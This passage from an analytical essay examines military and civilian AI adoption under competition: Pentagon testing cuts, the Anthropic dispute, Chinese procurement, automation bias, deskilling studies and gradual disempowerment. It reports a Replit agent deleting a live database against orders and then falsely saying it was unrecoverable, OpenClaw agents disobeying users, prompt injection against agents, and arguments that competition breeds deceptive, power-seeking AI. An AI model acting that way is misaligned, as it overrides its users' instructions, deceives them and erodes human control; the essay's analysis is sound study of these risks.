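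Hegseth said in a speech that the department now treated barriers such as testing as "operational risks" (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*). A tool is useless if testing delays it until after the battle, but its failure during the battle would also be an operational risk.

### What had changed by late 2026

The most visible result is the spread of the chatbot platform GenAI.mil, which opened in December 2025. About 80,000 people in the department used generative AI at the time, and by June 1.5 million used the platform (DefenseScoop, 2026). On 22 September a senior official said that 1.7 million of the three million staff had used it, about 500,000 of them nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). Two days later an official was reported as claiming more than 2 million users in one week (Graham,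 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The two totals are hard to reconcile, so at least one must be out of date or count something other than people.

According to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*, early users praised the platform for memos and slides, but some doubted that it was a "military force multiplier". More ambitious uses followed. The head of a Pentagon task force said in November that an AI agent built by his own team had cut one of the 101st Airborne Division's cyber tasks from 100 hours to 15 (MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*). The figure doesn't measure accuracy.

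Other parts of the plan moved slowly. Hegseth said in January that xAI's Grok would join the platform that month, but the department didn't announce the arrival of Grok and ChatGPT until the end of August. Kane and Chaudhry, two policy analysts, write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026) that the department also missed its July deadline for the priority projects' first demonstrations. A security approval can still take 12 to 18 months. In a mid-2026 survey they cite, no decision-maker in the department reported getting one in under six months.

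The department has cut its testing capacity more quickly. According to Kane and Chaudhry, Hegseth roughly halved the staff of its independent testing office in May 2025, and the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. Although Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, he and Kane call the removal of old barriers overdue. They object that the department hasn't built anything to replace the checks.

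A presidential memorandum of June 2026 again ordered faster adoption, but also required AI systems to be "robust, steerable, controllable" (White House (2026), *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*). Kane and Chaudhry object that it put no office in charge of this requirement and directed no funding to it. In October Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and by early December an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for it (Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

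#### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon was demanding "any lawful use" before Hegseth's memorandum. It began using Anthropic's Claude in March 2025 under the company's restrictions, but that September it insisted on all lawful uses. According to Anthropic's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company gave up every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Talks broke down in February 2026. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work.

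The Pentagon used two different laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and courts have ruled differently on the two designations. In August a federal judge in California called one "illegal and baseless" and found that the government was punishing Anthropic for its criticism (MeriTalk, *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks that the contract allowed (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would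 probably grant the request.

The Pentagon has a serious argument, since few people would want a software company to decide how a country fights. Kane and Chaudhry accept much of it. But the dispute also shows how competition between suppliers can weaken limits on use. On 1 May the department raised the number of AI companies it authorises for its most secret networks from one to eight. If one company refuses a use, others are now ready to replace it. Even if all eight preferred a limit, each would risk losing business by insisting on it alone.

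### What China's armed forces are buying

China's 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare" was on the horizon, and its military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), has been buying AI for years. Much of the public evidence comes from researchers who read its procurement notices in Chinese. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Ryan Fedasiuk and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined 343 AI contracts from 2020. The PLA was buying AI to analyse intelligence, predict when equipment would fail, conduct information warfare, and help uncrewed vehicles navigate and recognise targets. The report estimated that the PLA spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI.

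A later CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), covered 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. Many of the winners were private companies and universities rather than the old state arms makers. This resembles the American reliance on commercial suppliers and makes it harder for outsiders to tell which Chinese technology is military.

Chinese researchers also want AI to speed up decisions. Reuters reported in 2025 that a team at Xi'an Technological University had used DeepSeek's model to assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task the team said would take human planners 48 hours. Much like the American figure of 15 hours, this is the developers' own claim about speed.

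These sources tell us more about what the PLA buys and hopes for than about what its units use. They leave out secret contracts, and a purchase may achieve as little as the Chinese hospitals' DeepSeek machines did. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of CSET, draws on dozens of Chinese journal articles in which defence experts worried about poor data, weak networks and systems they couldn't fully trust. An American official could cite the contracts as proof that China is racing ahead, while a Chinese official could cite the articles and Hegseth's claim of an American lead as proof that China has to hurry.

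### The security dilemma

Two countries can get into this position even if neither plans to attack. In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the American political scientist Robert Jervis explained that many of the steps a state takes to be safer make other states less safe. When those states respond, the first may end up in more danger than before. He argued that the problem is worse when attack is easier than defence, and when states can't tell preparations for one from preparations for the other.

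| | Others can tell defence from attack | Others can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Defence is easier | Safest case | States alarm each other, but all can still be fairly safe |
| Attack is easier | Aggressors are dangerous, but their weapons give them away | Most dangerous case |

Neighbours can see that a country's border forts protect it without threatening anyone, but the purpose of software is much harder to judge. An AI system that matches satellite images to a database can warn of an invasion or choose targets for one, and an update could change its purpose overnight. A rival may learn that an army has bought the system but not whether its officers rely on it. Even the Pentagon's own figures for GenAI.mil were inconsistent, and an analyst in Beijing is unlikely to have better ones.

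Suppose two countries each have 20 army units that use AI to find targets, and each would be content to match the other. But each can estimate the other's number only to within a factor of two, and plans for the highest number in that range.

1. Each knows that the other might have 40 such units, so it builds up to 40.
2. The other might now have 80, so each builds up to 80.
3. The numbers keep doubling until money or trained people run out.

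If satellites could count the units, both countries would stop at 20. Satellite photographs corrected the American overestimate of Soviet missiles in the early 1960s, but they cannot show how deeply an army has adopted AI.

But states don't always plan for the worst. By Powell's reasoning, the United States and China can safely plan for the middle of the range as long as their nuclear weapons would survive an attack. They would lose some of this security if either feared that the other's AI could find its missile submarines or disable its warning systems.

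### When officers defer to the machine

The dilemma pushes armies to adopt AI quickly, but the harm this does depends partly on whether officers notice the AI's mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. It can lead people to act on bad advice, or to overlook a danger because the machine gave no warning.

In 2003 American Patriot air-defence batteries in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Because the batteries ran mostly automatically, their operators had learned to trust them. A Pentagon task force later found that the operators had no way to question the system's sensor data when its assumptions failed. Kane and Chaudhry point out that the Patriot was a mature system with one narrow job, while the Pentagon now fields immature language models for a broad range of tasks.

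People can also make the opposite mistake of trusting a machine too little. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, which was a reason to hold fire, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, examined when people defer to AI, using an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants tried to identify aircraft on their own, then saw advice supposedly from a human analyst or an AI and could change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more.

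If soldiers behave the same way, rapid adoption is risky because it creates many users with a little knowledge. Most of the 1.7 million people who have used GenAI.mil started within the past year. But the participants were members of the public, nobody would die if they were wrong, and officers have training and legal duties that might make them more careful.

Research on officers mostly concerns their attitudes. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer and scholar, surveyed senior officers at American war colleges in 2023 and found that their trust in AI-enabled weapons depended partly on human oversight. Their preference is reassuring, but an officer who favours oversight may still approve a wrong recommendation when tired. Kane and Chaudhry call for experiments that measure how closely operators check the AI's advice at the speed of real operations.

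How often officers should overrule a targeting system also depends on whether it is more accurate than human analysts. In a 2024 army evaluation, the Pentagon's Maven targeting system identified 60 per cent of objects correctly, and human analysts 84 per cent. An analyst who always deferred to Maven would have made 24 more mistakes in every hundred identifications. Maven may have become more accurate than the analysts since then, in which case officers should overrule it less often, but they can't know without a newer test.

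### Less time to check

American targeting doctrine requires staff to identify the target positively, estimate the harm to civilians and get a legal review before a commander approves a strike. These steps take time, and AI produces targets much faster than people used to. Kane and Chaudhry report that US Central Command used Claude, through Maven, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. The project's claimed rate is now 5,000 a day.

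If 100 people review targets in 12-hour shifts, they have a combined 72,000 minutes a day. They can spend 72 minutes on each target if there are 1,000 a day, but only about 14 if there are 5,000. If a proper review takes half an hour, they can finish only 2,400 a day, so more than half of the 5,000 targets would get a hurried review or none.

An army could keep the half-hour review by employing about 210 people instead of 100. In this situation, commanders choose to check less when they add targets without adding reviewers. The AI doesn't require this, but a monthly report on deployment speed gives them a reason to do it.

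Extra reviewers can't help when a single decision has to be quick. If a missile will arrive in 90 seconds, a hundred people have no more time to consider it than one does. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes a system designed for that kind of speed, so commanders may soon face this problem more often. Rivals can also shorten each other's deadlines. If both sides cut decision time from ten minutes to two, neither gains an advantage, but both have eight fewer minutes to notice a mistake.

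Israel's Lavender system shows how little human review may remain. It flagged about 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants, according to an investigation by *+972 Magazine* that Kane and Chaudhry cite. Officers put its error rate at 10 per cent, which would mean about 3,700 people were wrongly flagged, and reviewers reportedly spent around 20 seconds on each decision. The Israeli military disputes parts of the investigation.

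Targeting mistakes in a war that uses AI can have other causes. An American strike on an Iranian school killed 156 people, 120 of them children, and Kane and Chaudhry say the evidence so far points to outdated intelligence and unconnected databases. More thorough use of software might have prevented those errors, but faster targeting could also have made them harder to catch, because someone needs time to check how old the intelligence is.

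### The cost of waiting

Delay can also kill people, by keeping dangerous software in use when a safer version exists. CSET's study of how the American government approves software quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that software was the reason "a bunch of civilians had died". He said critical fixes for known faults had been "sitting on the shelf", waiting for security approval.

Suppose a new warning system would save two soldiers a month, and six months of testing would remove a 10 per cent chance of an error that kills 100 people. Waiting would mean 12 deaths, while hurrying would mean 10 on average, so the army should hurry. If the chance of the error were 20 per cent, hurrying would mean 20 deaths on average, and the army should test first. Hegseth's comparison may therefore be right for some systems and wrong for others. His memorandum covers both chatbots that draft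 job descriptions, where the comparison is easiest to defend, and systems that pick targets, where it is hardest. Someone has to do at least some of the testing to learn whether the chance of an error is 10 or 20 per cent.

Armed forces also have reasons to want reliable tools. Soldiers may die if their equipment fails, and officers stop using systems they don't trust. The US Army's cyber command seems to be acting on this. In October 2026 its commander said that people check the work of its AI agents every day, and that the command gives them more independence only as they prove reliable (MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026)). But this self-interest protects soldiers better than civilians near a target, because an army suffers most of the harm when its AI misses an incoming rocket, and much less when its AI mistakes a house for a command post.

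American officials add that their country can't safely slow down alone. When people called for a slowdown in September, the Pentagon's AI chief replied that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". That argument doesn't rule out an agreement between both sides to test more.

### Whether this is an arms race

Hegseth's memorandum refers to "the AI arms race". Scharre, the analyst who had warned about America's slow defence bureaucracy, disputes the term in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He found no sign that rivals were raising their military spending on AI unusually fast in response to each other. AI took up less than 1 per cent of the Pentagon's budget, according to estimates at the time. He also objected that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon, so an army that adopts it for payroll isn't arming itself.

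Spending has risen since. For 2026 the Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, a little over 1 per cent of a defence budget of about $1 trillion. This category differs from the one Scharre used, but the share is still small. Judged by spending, his conclusion probably holds, though budgets are a weaker measure when armies can use commercial models that private investors have paid to develop.

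Scharre still warned that fear of falling behind could lead countries to cut testing short and field unsafe systems, and that each side's efforts to react faster could reduce human control without leaving either better off. Hegseth's memorandum is stronger evidence for this danger than for an arms race in the usual sense, because it treats testing as an obstacle and cites the race as the reason. This kind of race could easily go unnoticed in military budgets, since skipping tests saves money.

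## What hurried adoption does to safety

An army that fields untested AI can usually keep the failures secret. Hospitals, banks and software firms find that harder, so civilian use provides better evidence of what goes wrong when people adopt AI in a hurry. Some tools fail outright or let attackers in. Others work well but leave users less able to do the job themselves, or to notice when the tool does it badly. Some researchers also fear that people will hand over one decision after another until they can't take them back. Not all of this is evidence against racing, because people also adopt unsafe tools out of curiosity or laziness, even when they have no rival.

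### OpenClaw in China

The open-source agent OpenClaw, which spread quickly in China in early 2026, is an example of adoption outpacing controls. To do jobs such as sorting email, managing a calendar or checking in for flights, it needs access to a user's accounts and permission to run commands on her computer. ThaiCERT's *Warning for OpenClaw Users* (2026) summarises a Chinese advisory warning that the program combined these broad permissions with weak default security settings. An attacker who manipulated the agent could therefore obtain passwords or confidential business data. One method is prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in a web page, for example, and the agent follows them as though they came from its owner.

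Chinese officials warned against OpenClaw and promoted it at the same time:

- **5 February.** China's industrial cybersecurity response team warned that badly configured copies could expose organisations to attack, according to NTD's *China's OpenClaw AI Boom Turns Into a Security Crackdown*.
- **6 March.** Hundreds of people queued outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen for free help with installing it, as EyeShenzhen (2026) reported.
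- **7 March.** Shenzhen's Longgang district published a draft plan to support OpenClaw businesses. Reuters' *China's Shenzhen backs OpenClaw AI with subsidies despite Beijing's security concerns* says it offered up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) to companies that built notable applications.
- **By 9 March.** The industry ministry had found high-risk settings in some copies and issued a security alert.
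- **Later that week.** The central government warned state agencies and enterprises not to install OpenClaw on office computers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*. The national cybersecurity centre gave banks the same advice, according to heise online's *AI bot hype in China*.
- **14 March.** Longgang held an OpenClaw conference at which engineers installed the program for free, as described in KrASIA's *OpenClaw becomes latest AI craze for China's local governments*.

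The first warning came a month before the craze, so local officials and the public could have known about the danger, but they went ahead anyway.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's platform economy is an AI deployment engine* counts 85,000 active copies in China in mid-March and 48,900 in the United States, and treats this as a sign of China's advantage in adoption. But China has about four times as many people, so Americans were running more than twice as many copies per person.

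So-called "lobster victims" (OpenClaw's logo is a lobster) reported that agents had deleted documents or disobeyed orders. In February, according to ForkLog, OpenClaw had also deleted a Meta researcher's email despite being told not to. These are anecdotes, and the official notices describe weaknesses that attackers could exploit but don't count how many did, so the harm could have been small or large.

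#### Whether competition caused it

Some users did install OpenClaw for fear of being left behind. Sun Lei, a personnel manager in one of the Beijing queues, said she was "worried about falling behind in technological developments", according to the Los Angeles Times' *The U.S.-China AI gap has closed*. She also hoped it would help her screen CVs, which would be useful whether or not others adopted it. Peter Steinberger, the Austrian programmer who created OpenClaw, gave Bloomberg his impression, without figures, that some American companies might fire people for using it and many Chinese ones might do so for not using it.

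Rivalry is easiest to see among local governments. Six districts published draft subsidies within a week, offering up to 20 million yuan to a single recipient. *China's OpenClaw push* (Cheng, 2026) concludes that the districts were competing with each other. Competition could explain why their plans were nearly identical, but so could officials copying a neighbour or all responding to the national "AI Plus" plan. Beijing and Shanghai also want technology companies, but they offered no incentives of this kind.

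Competition therefore probably helped spread OpenClaw, but it didn't make the program insecure. Steinberger published it in November 2025, well before any Chinese district offered money for it. We don't know how many people would have waited for safer settings if nobody around them had been installing it.

### Two failures with less sign of a race

In July 2025 the American software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, a company that lets people write programs by describing what they want. Although he had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then falsely told him that he couldn't restore the database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said this should never have been possible, and within days the company began automatically separating each customer's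 test database from the live one.

Software firms have kept development and production databases separate for decades, but Replit released an agent that could destroy data before it added this standard protection. Replit may have been hurrying to keep up with the many other companies that sell coding agents, but nobody has shown this, and its engineers may just not have foreseen the failure. Since the fix took days, skipping it can't have saved the company much time.

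The same summer, Deloitte's Australian branch gave the government a report on the computer system that penalises welfare claimants. The report, which cost about A$440,000, cited academic papers that didn't exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. After a university researcher noticed, Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used a language model and agreed to repay part of the fee. Looking up the references would have exposed the errors. Consultancies compete on price and speed, but lawyers working alone have also submitted invented cases to courts, so here too we can only assume that competition was the cause.

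### Skills that people lose or never learn

People who check an AI's work need to be able to do a fair amount of it themselves. Deloitte's errors were discovered because a researcher knew the field well enough to doubt the references.

#### Doctors who worked with AI

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined whether doctors who are used to AI get worse at finding bowel growths without it. Their study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, appeared in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*. It covered four centres in Poland that introduced an AI tool at the end of 2021. The tool marks possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, on the camera image. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

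After the tool arrived, doctors could use it on some dates but not others. The researchers could therefore compare examinations done without AI in the three months before it arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

| | Colonoscopies | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tool arrived, without AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
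| After it arrived, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

When doctors worked without AI, the share of examinations in which they found adenomas was 6 percentage points lower than before they started using it (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), a drop of about a fifth. One explanation is that they had come to rely on the tool to show them where to look and searched less carefully without it.

But the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for three months, so something else may have changed at the same time. The study includes 1,382 examinations from the later period and 795 from the earlier one, and busier doctors may find fewer adenomas. If the doctors had only lost their unaided skill, we would also expect them to do at least as well with AI as they had before it arrived, yet the last row of the table shows that they found adenomas in a smaller share of examinations.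 Either the tool only partly made up for the lost skill, or patients or working conditions had changed in a way that lowered all the later results. Three months is also a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill.

#### Programmers who learned with AI

A junior worker who relies on AI may never acquire the skill. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested this in an experiment for Anthropic with 52 mostly junior programmers. They knew the language Python but not Trio, a set of tools for writing programs that do several things at once. Everyone used Trio to build two small features, and a random half could ask an AI assistant for help, including for the finished code.

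All of them then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50 per cent, and the others 67 per cent. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill programmers need most to check an AI's work. The AI users had finished the task about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance.

Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Those who left most of the work to it typically scored below 40 per cent, while those who asked it to explain things averaged 65 per cent or more. But the researchers sorted people into these groups afterwards, and each group was small. The programmers who asked for explanations may have been more curious people who would have learned more anyway.

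Random assignment makes this better evidence of cause and effect than the colonoscopy study. It is weaker evidence about careers, because participants took the quiz right after a single short task. A programmer who learns little from her first hour with Trio might catch up over the next month, or might fall further behind if she uses AI every day. The assistant also only answered questions, while current agents do far more of the work themselves.

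#### Why lost skill makes AI less safe

If an AI makes 10 serious errors in every 1,000 decisions and a reviewer catches 8 of them, 2 get through. A few years later, the AI might make only 4 errors, but if the reviewer is out of practice and catches only half of them, 2 still get through. A hospital that measured only the AI's accuracy would see it improve and not notice that patients were no safer.

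A skilled reviewer can also fail because of automation bias, but more training or time might help. A reviewer who never learned the work can spend an hour on a decision and still miss the mistake. She also can't take over when the system fails, or judge whether a new version is worse than the old one.

Neither study tested the effect of competition. The Polish centres were taking part in a trial, and the programmers weren't competing with anyone. Judging from firms' incentives, competition could plausibly make the problem worse, because practising without AI takes time. A software firm that has its juniors write some code by hand will deliver later than one that doesn't, and the benefit may go to whichever firm hires them next.

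### How people might lose control by degrees

If firms keep handing work to AI, they may stop needing reviewers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that humanity could lose control of its future in this way, without a sudden takeover or any AI that seeks power.

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers.
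2. As AI becomes better and cheaper than people at this work, companies and governments need people less.
3. Competition pushes each of them to replace people, since one that keeps them pays more or acts more slowly than its rivals.
4. People whose work nobody needs have less power to insist on their interests, for example by going on strike.
5. Changes in one area spread to others. Companies run by AI can lobby for laws that suit them, and a state that gets most of its taxes from those companies has less reason to listen to voters.
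6. Eventually people have too little influence left to reverse the process.

Hendrycks (2023) gave a similar account of how competition drives delegation earlier, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. In a story he describes as speculative, a company's staff check their AI's output carefully at first. After months without a correction, the company drops the checks to save money. It then gives the AI vaguer goals, access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies that hold back from delegating lose business to less cautious competitors.

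Hendrycks also argues that competition shapes the AI systems themselves. An AI instructed not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one instructed never to break it, so it will tend to do better and other companies will copy it. He expects this kind of selection, over many generations, to produce AI that deceives people and seeks power.

#### How quickly delegation could spread

An industry might have cautious firms doing 90 per cent of the business and firms that let AI work unsupervised doing the other 10 per cent. If the second group grows 5 per cent a year faster than the first, it will reach half the market in about 45 years, or in 12 if it grows 20 per cent faster. This can happen without any manager changing her mind, although many would probably copy the faster-growing firms and speed it up.

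A serious failure can erase the advantage a firm gains by using AI without supervision. Suppose such a firm grows 5 per cent a year faster than cautious rivals, starting at the same size. After ten years it is 63 per cent larger than they are, but if it loses 40 per cent of its business to one serious failure in that time, it ends up about 2 per cent smaller. Competition therefore favours delegation only if firms lose less from failures than they gain, which is most likely when the harm falls on people outside the firm.

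#### Technologies that became safer under competition

Aviation and nuclear power both became much safer while companies and countries competed to develop them. Boudry and Friederich use these examples against Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?*. Passengers care about crashes, regulators set strict standards, and courts make careless companies pay. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious failures in the airline's security, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy.

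Boudry and Friederich also question whether "natural selection" is the right description. They compare AI to domesticated animals, whose breeders decide which ones reproduce, and argue that people can choose obedient systems as long as people decide which ones to build, copy and withdraw. Boudry and Friederich accept that domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe, since armies could select it for being lethal. They also accept that AI that can copy itself without supervision could be a grave danger.

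This answers Hendrycks's claim about deceptive AI better than it answers his claim about delegation. Even a perfectly obedient AI could put every firm that insists on checking its work out of business. The comparison with aviation also has limits, some of which they point out. A nuclear reactor can fail in a few well-understood ways, such as losing its coolant, whereas AI has so many uses that regulators would struggle to list its dangers in advance. Passengers also hear about plane crashes, but someone may never learn that a faulty AI rejected her loan application.

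Biologists disagree about how long people will control which AI systems reproduce. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people have that control, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they don't. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the three want central human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete". Boudry has since submitted a reply. In *What Does AI Want?*, he answers the title's question with "nothing much".

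#### Whether everyone would lose control, or only most people

Kulveit and colleagues' conclusion that people in general would have too little influence to reverse the process also has critics. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online essay, accepts that wages could disappear but points out that income would then go to the owners of capital, who are people. An owner could compete by letting AI run her investments without oversight and still collect the profits. Governments could also tax what AI systems earned. On this view, the likely danger is that a few people end up with nearly all the power. The essay's guess is that either this or a catastrophe caused by AI that doesn't do what its makers intended is about ten times as likely as everyone losing control to AI that does what its makers intended.

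Shareholders today offer some support for this. One commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* says they have little idea what the companies they own shares in are doing, but notes that people are usually happy to own shares anyway. *Also very rough response*, a reply to the essay, doubts that owning index funds or taxing AI would be enough. It also says the argument still works if "aligned" means only that an AI does what its developer wants and approves.

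The essay's objection narrows the claim but leaves most of the danger. Most people own little capital, so they would be almost as powerless in a world where only large owners have influence as in one where nobody does. The objection does weaken the idea that competition would drive the process on until nobody had influence. The leaders of a few governments and AI companies would have a strong interest in stopping before they lost power themselves, and there would be few enough of them to negotiate.

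#### Resistance along the way

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that every feedback in Kulveit and colleagues' account makes matters worse. He argues that people notice what is happening to them, organise and fight back, and that societies rarely slide into catastrophe without serious opposition. This doesn't fully reassure him, because he thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could cause major upheaval before the AI exists.

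The OpenClaw episode partly supports him. Several schools banned the program, the cybersecurity centre published a guide to using it safely, and in May three national agencies issued rules for AI agents. But the restraint came mainly from central authorities, which had no domestic rival, while district governments competing for the same companies kept offering subsidies. In a worldwide race, there would be no central government above the competitors to step in.

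People can also take back decisions they have delegated. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) notes that delegation alone doesn't amount to a permanent loss of control if people keep the right to decide, a replacement for the AI, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Deskilling threatens the replacement. A hospital has the legal right to switch off its AI, but it can use that right only while it employs doctors who can find adenomas without the AI.

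### Whether racing makes people careless

None of these cases shows that competition made anyone less careful. The best evidence that it can have this effect comes from a field where researchers race to publish first and a public database records the quality of their work.

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in the Protein Data Bank. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used these records in *Race to the Bottom* (*Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2025). They reasoned that a scientist who works longer on a structure gets a better result but runs a greater risk that someone else will publish it first. The most promising proteins attract the most teams, so Hill and Stein expected scientists to rush those most.

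They tested this in four steps.

1. They estimated how much attention each structure was likely to receive, using only what scientists knew about the protein beforehand.
2. They checked whether more promising structures attracted more competing teams.
3. They measured the time between collecting the data and depositing the structure.
4. They compared quality, using standard measures such as how much fine detail the data show and how well the finished model fits them.

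The more promising structures did attract more competition. Scientists finished them faster, and the results were worse.

Important proteins might also be harder to work on, which would lower quality even without a race. To check, Hill and Stein looked at structural genomics groups, which receive funding to map large numbers of proteins and gain less from being first. The links between promise, speed and quality were much weaker among these groups. If difficulty were the whole explanation, their work on promising proteins should have suffered just as much. These groups could still differ from other scientists in other ways, such as equipment or choice of projects, so the comparison is less conclusive than an experiment.

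The study supports one premise of the case against racing, that people are less careful when they hurry. Its subjects were professionals with reputations to protect, unlike the online players who raced for £2.

Firms that adopt AI would probably cut fewer corners than these scientists did, because they rarely compete for a single prize and may have to compensate the people they injure. But their carelessness could do more damage. A scientist knows roughly what another month of work would improve, whereas a firm that buys an AI tool may not know what to test. The scientists' rush also didn't necessarily make science worse off, because others could start using the structures sooner. Other scientists can inspect a poor structure and replace it with a better one, whereas nobody can undo the harm from a missed cancer.

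Researchers could study AI in a similar way by comparing hospitals that bought the same diagnostic tool, some of them just after a nearby competitor did. They could measure how long each hospital tested the tool and how many errors followed. If those that followed a competitor tested it for less time and made more errors, that would be much better evidence than the history of OpenClaw.

### What delay costs patients

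Slow adoption also harms people, though they are harder to identify than the victims of a failed tool. A woman whose cancer is missed at a screening usually cannot know that an AI would have found it.

The MASAI trial in Sweden, which began in April 2021, randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every scan. In the other group, an AI estimated each woman's risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read most of these scans, and two read those with the highest risk. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard screening. Using AI also cut readings by radiologists by 44 per cent, with almost no increase in false alarms.

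At those rates, a country that screens a million women a year would miss about 1,400 cancers at screening if it delayed by a year. Not all of the women with these cancers would be harmed, because some cancers grow too slowly to matter and others would be found soon afterwards. The trial's final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, help to show how much the extra detection achieved. Doctors diagnosed 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women between screenings in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. This showed that AI screening was not meaningfully worse than standard screening, but not that it was better. The results don't yet show how many lives AI screening saved.

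Those results came almost five years after the first woman was screened. A health service that waited for them could be confident that the AI didn't miss more of the cancers that matter, but it went without the extra detection in the meantime.

The risk of deskilling doesn't by itself justify such a delay. If working with AI made radiologists a fifth worse at finding cancers without it, as the Polish study might suggest for colonoscopy, they would find 4.0 cancers per 1,000 women on days when the system was down. The system would have to be down on more than 58 per cent of days before screening found fewer cancers than it did without AI. A greater danger is that the AI starts to miss tumours while seeming to work, perhaps after a software update or a change of scanner. Patients would then depend on radiologists still being able to find those tumours themselves.

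## What could let rivals take more care

A public health service can wait for trial results because no competitor will take its patients in the meantime, but firms and armies with rivals need another reason to wait.

The two courier firms skipped a month of trials of their AI assistant because each stood to gain 3 by doing so, but both ended with 6 instead of 10. The table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time.

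| Change | Gain from hurrying | What each firm ends with |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 6 |
| A hurried firm pays for half the harm, not a third | 2 | 6 |
| A hurried firm pays for all the harm | −1 | 10 |
| A firm that skips trials pays an average fine of 4 | −1 | 10 |
| Trials take a week instead of a month | −0.75 | 10 |
| The untested assistant does half as much harm | 4 | 9 |

A small increase in liability has no effect here, because hurrying is still more profitable. A safer assistant gives firms more reason to hurry, since a firm that hurries pays less in damages, but both firms still end up better off than before.

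### Making adopters pay for harm

In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But the award was only about C$800, and few people would go to a tribunal for that. If one misled passenger in ten makes a claim, the airline bears about a tenth of the harm. A courier firm would have to bear more than five-sixths of the harm it caused before taking care became more profitable than rushing.

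A small firm can also do more damage than it can pay for. A start-up worth $1 million loses no more from an accident that costs $200 million than from one that costs $2 million. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers charged careless firms more. From 1866 the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company inspected the boilers it insured, which gave factory owners a reason to repair bad ones. Insurers know much less about AI, and in 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several American insurers had asked regulators to let them exclude it from business policies. Insurance could even encourage haste if every firm paid the same premium, because the insurer would pay for careless firms' accidents.

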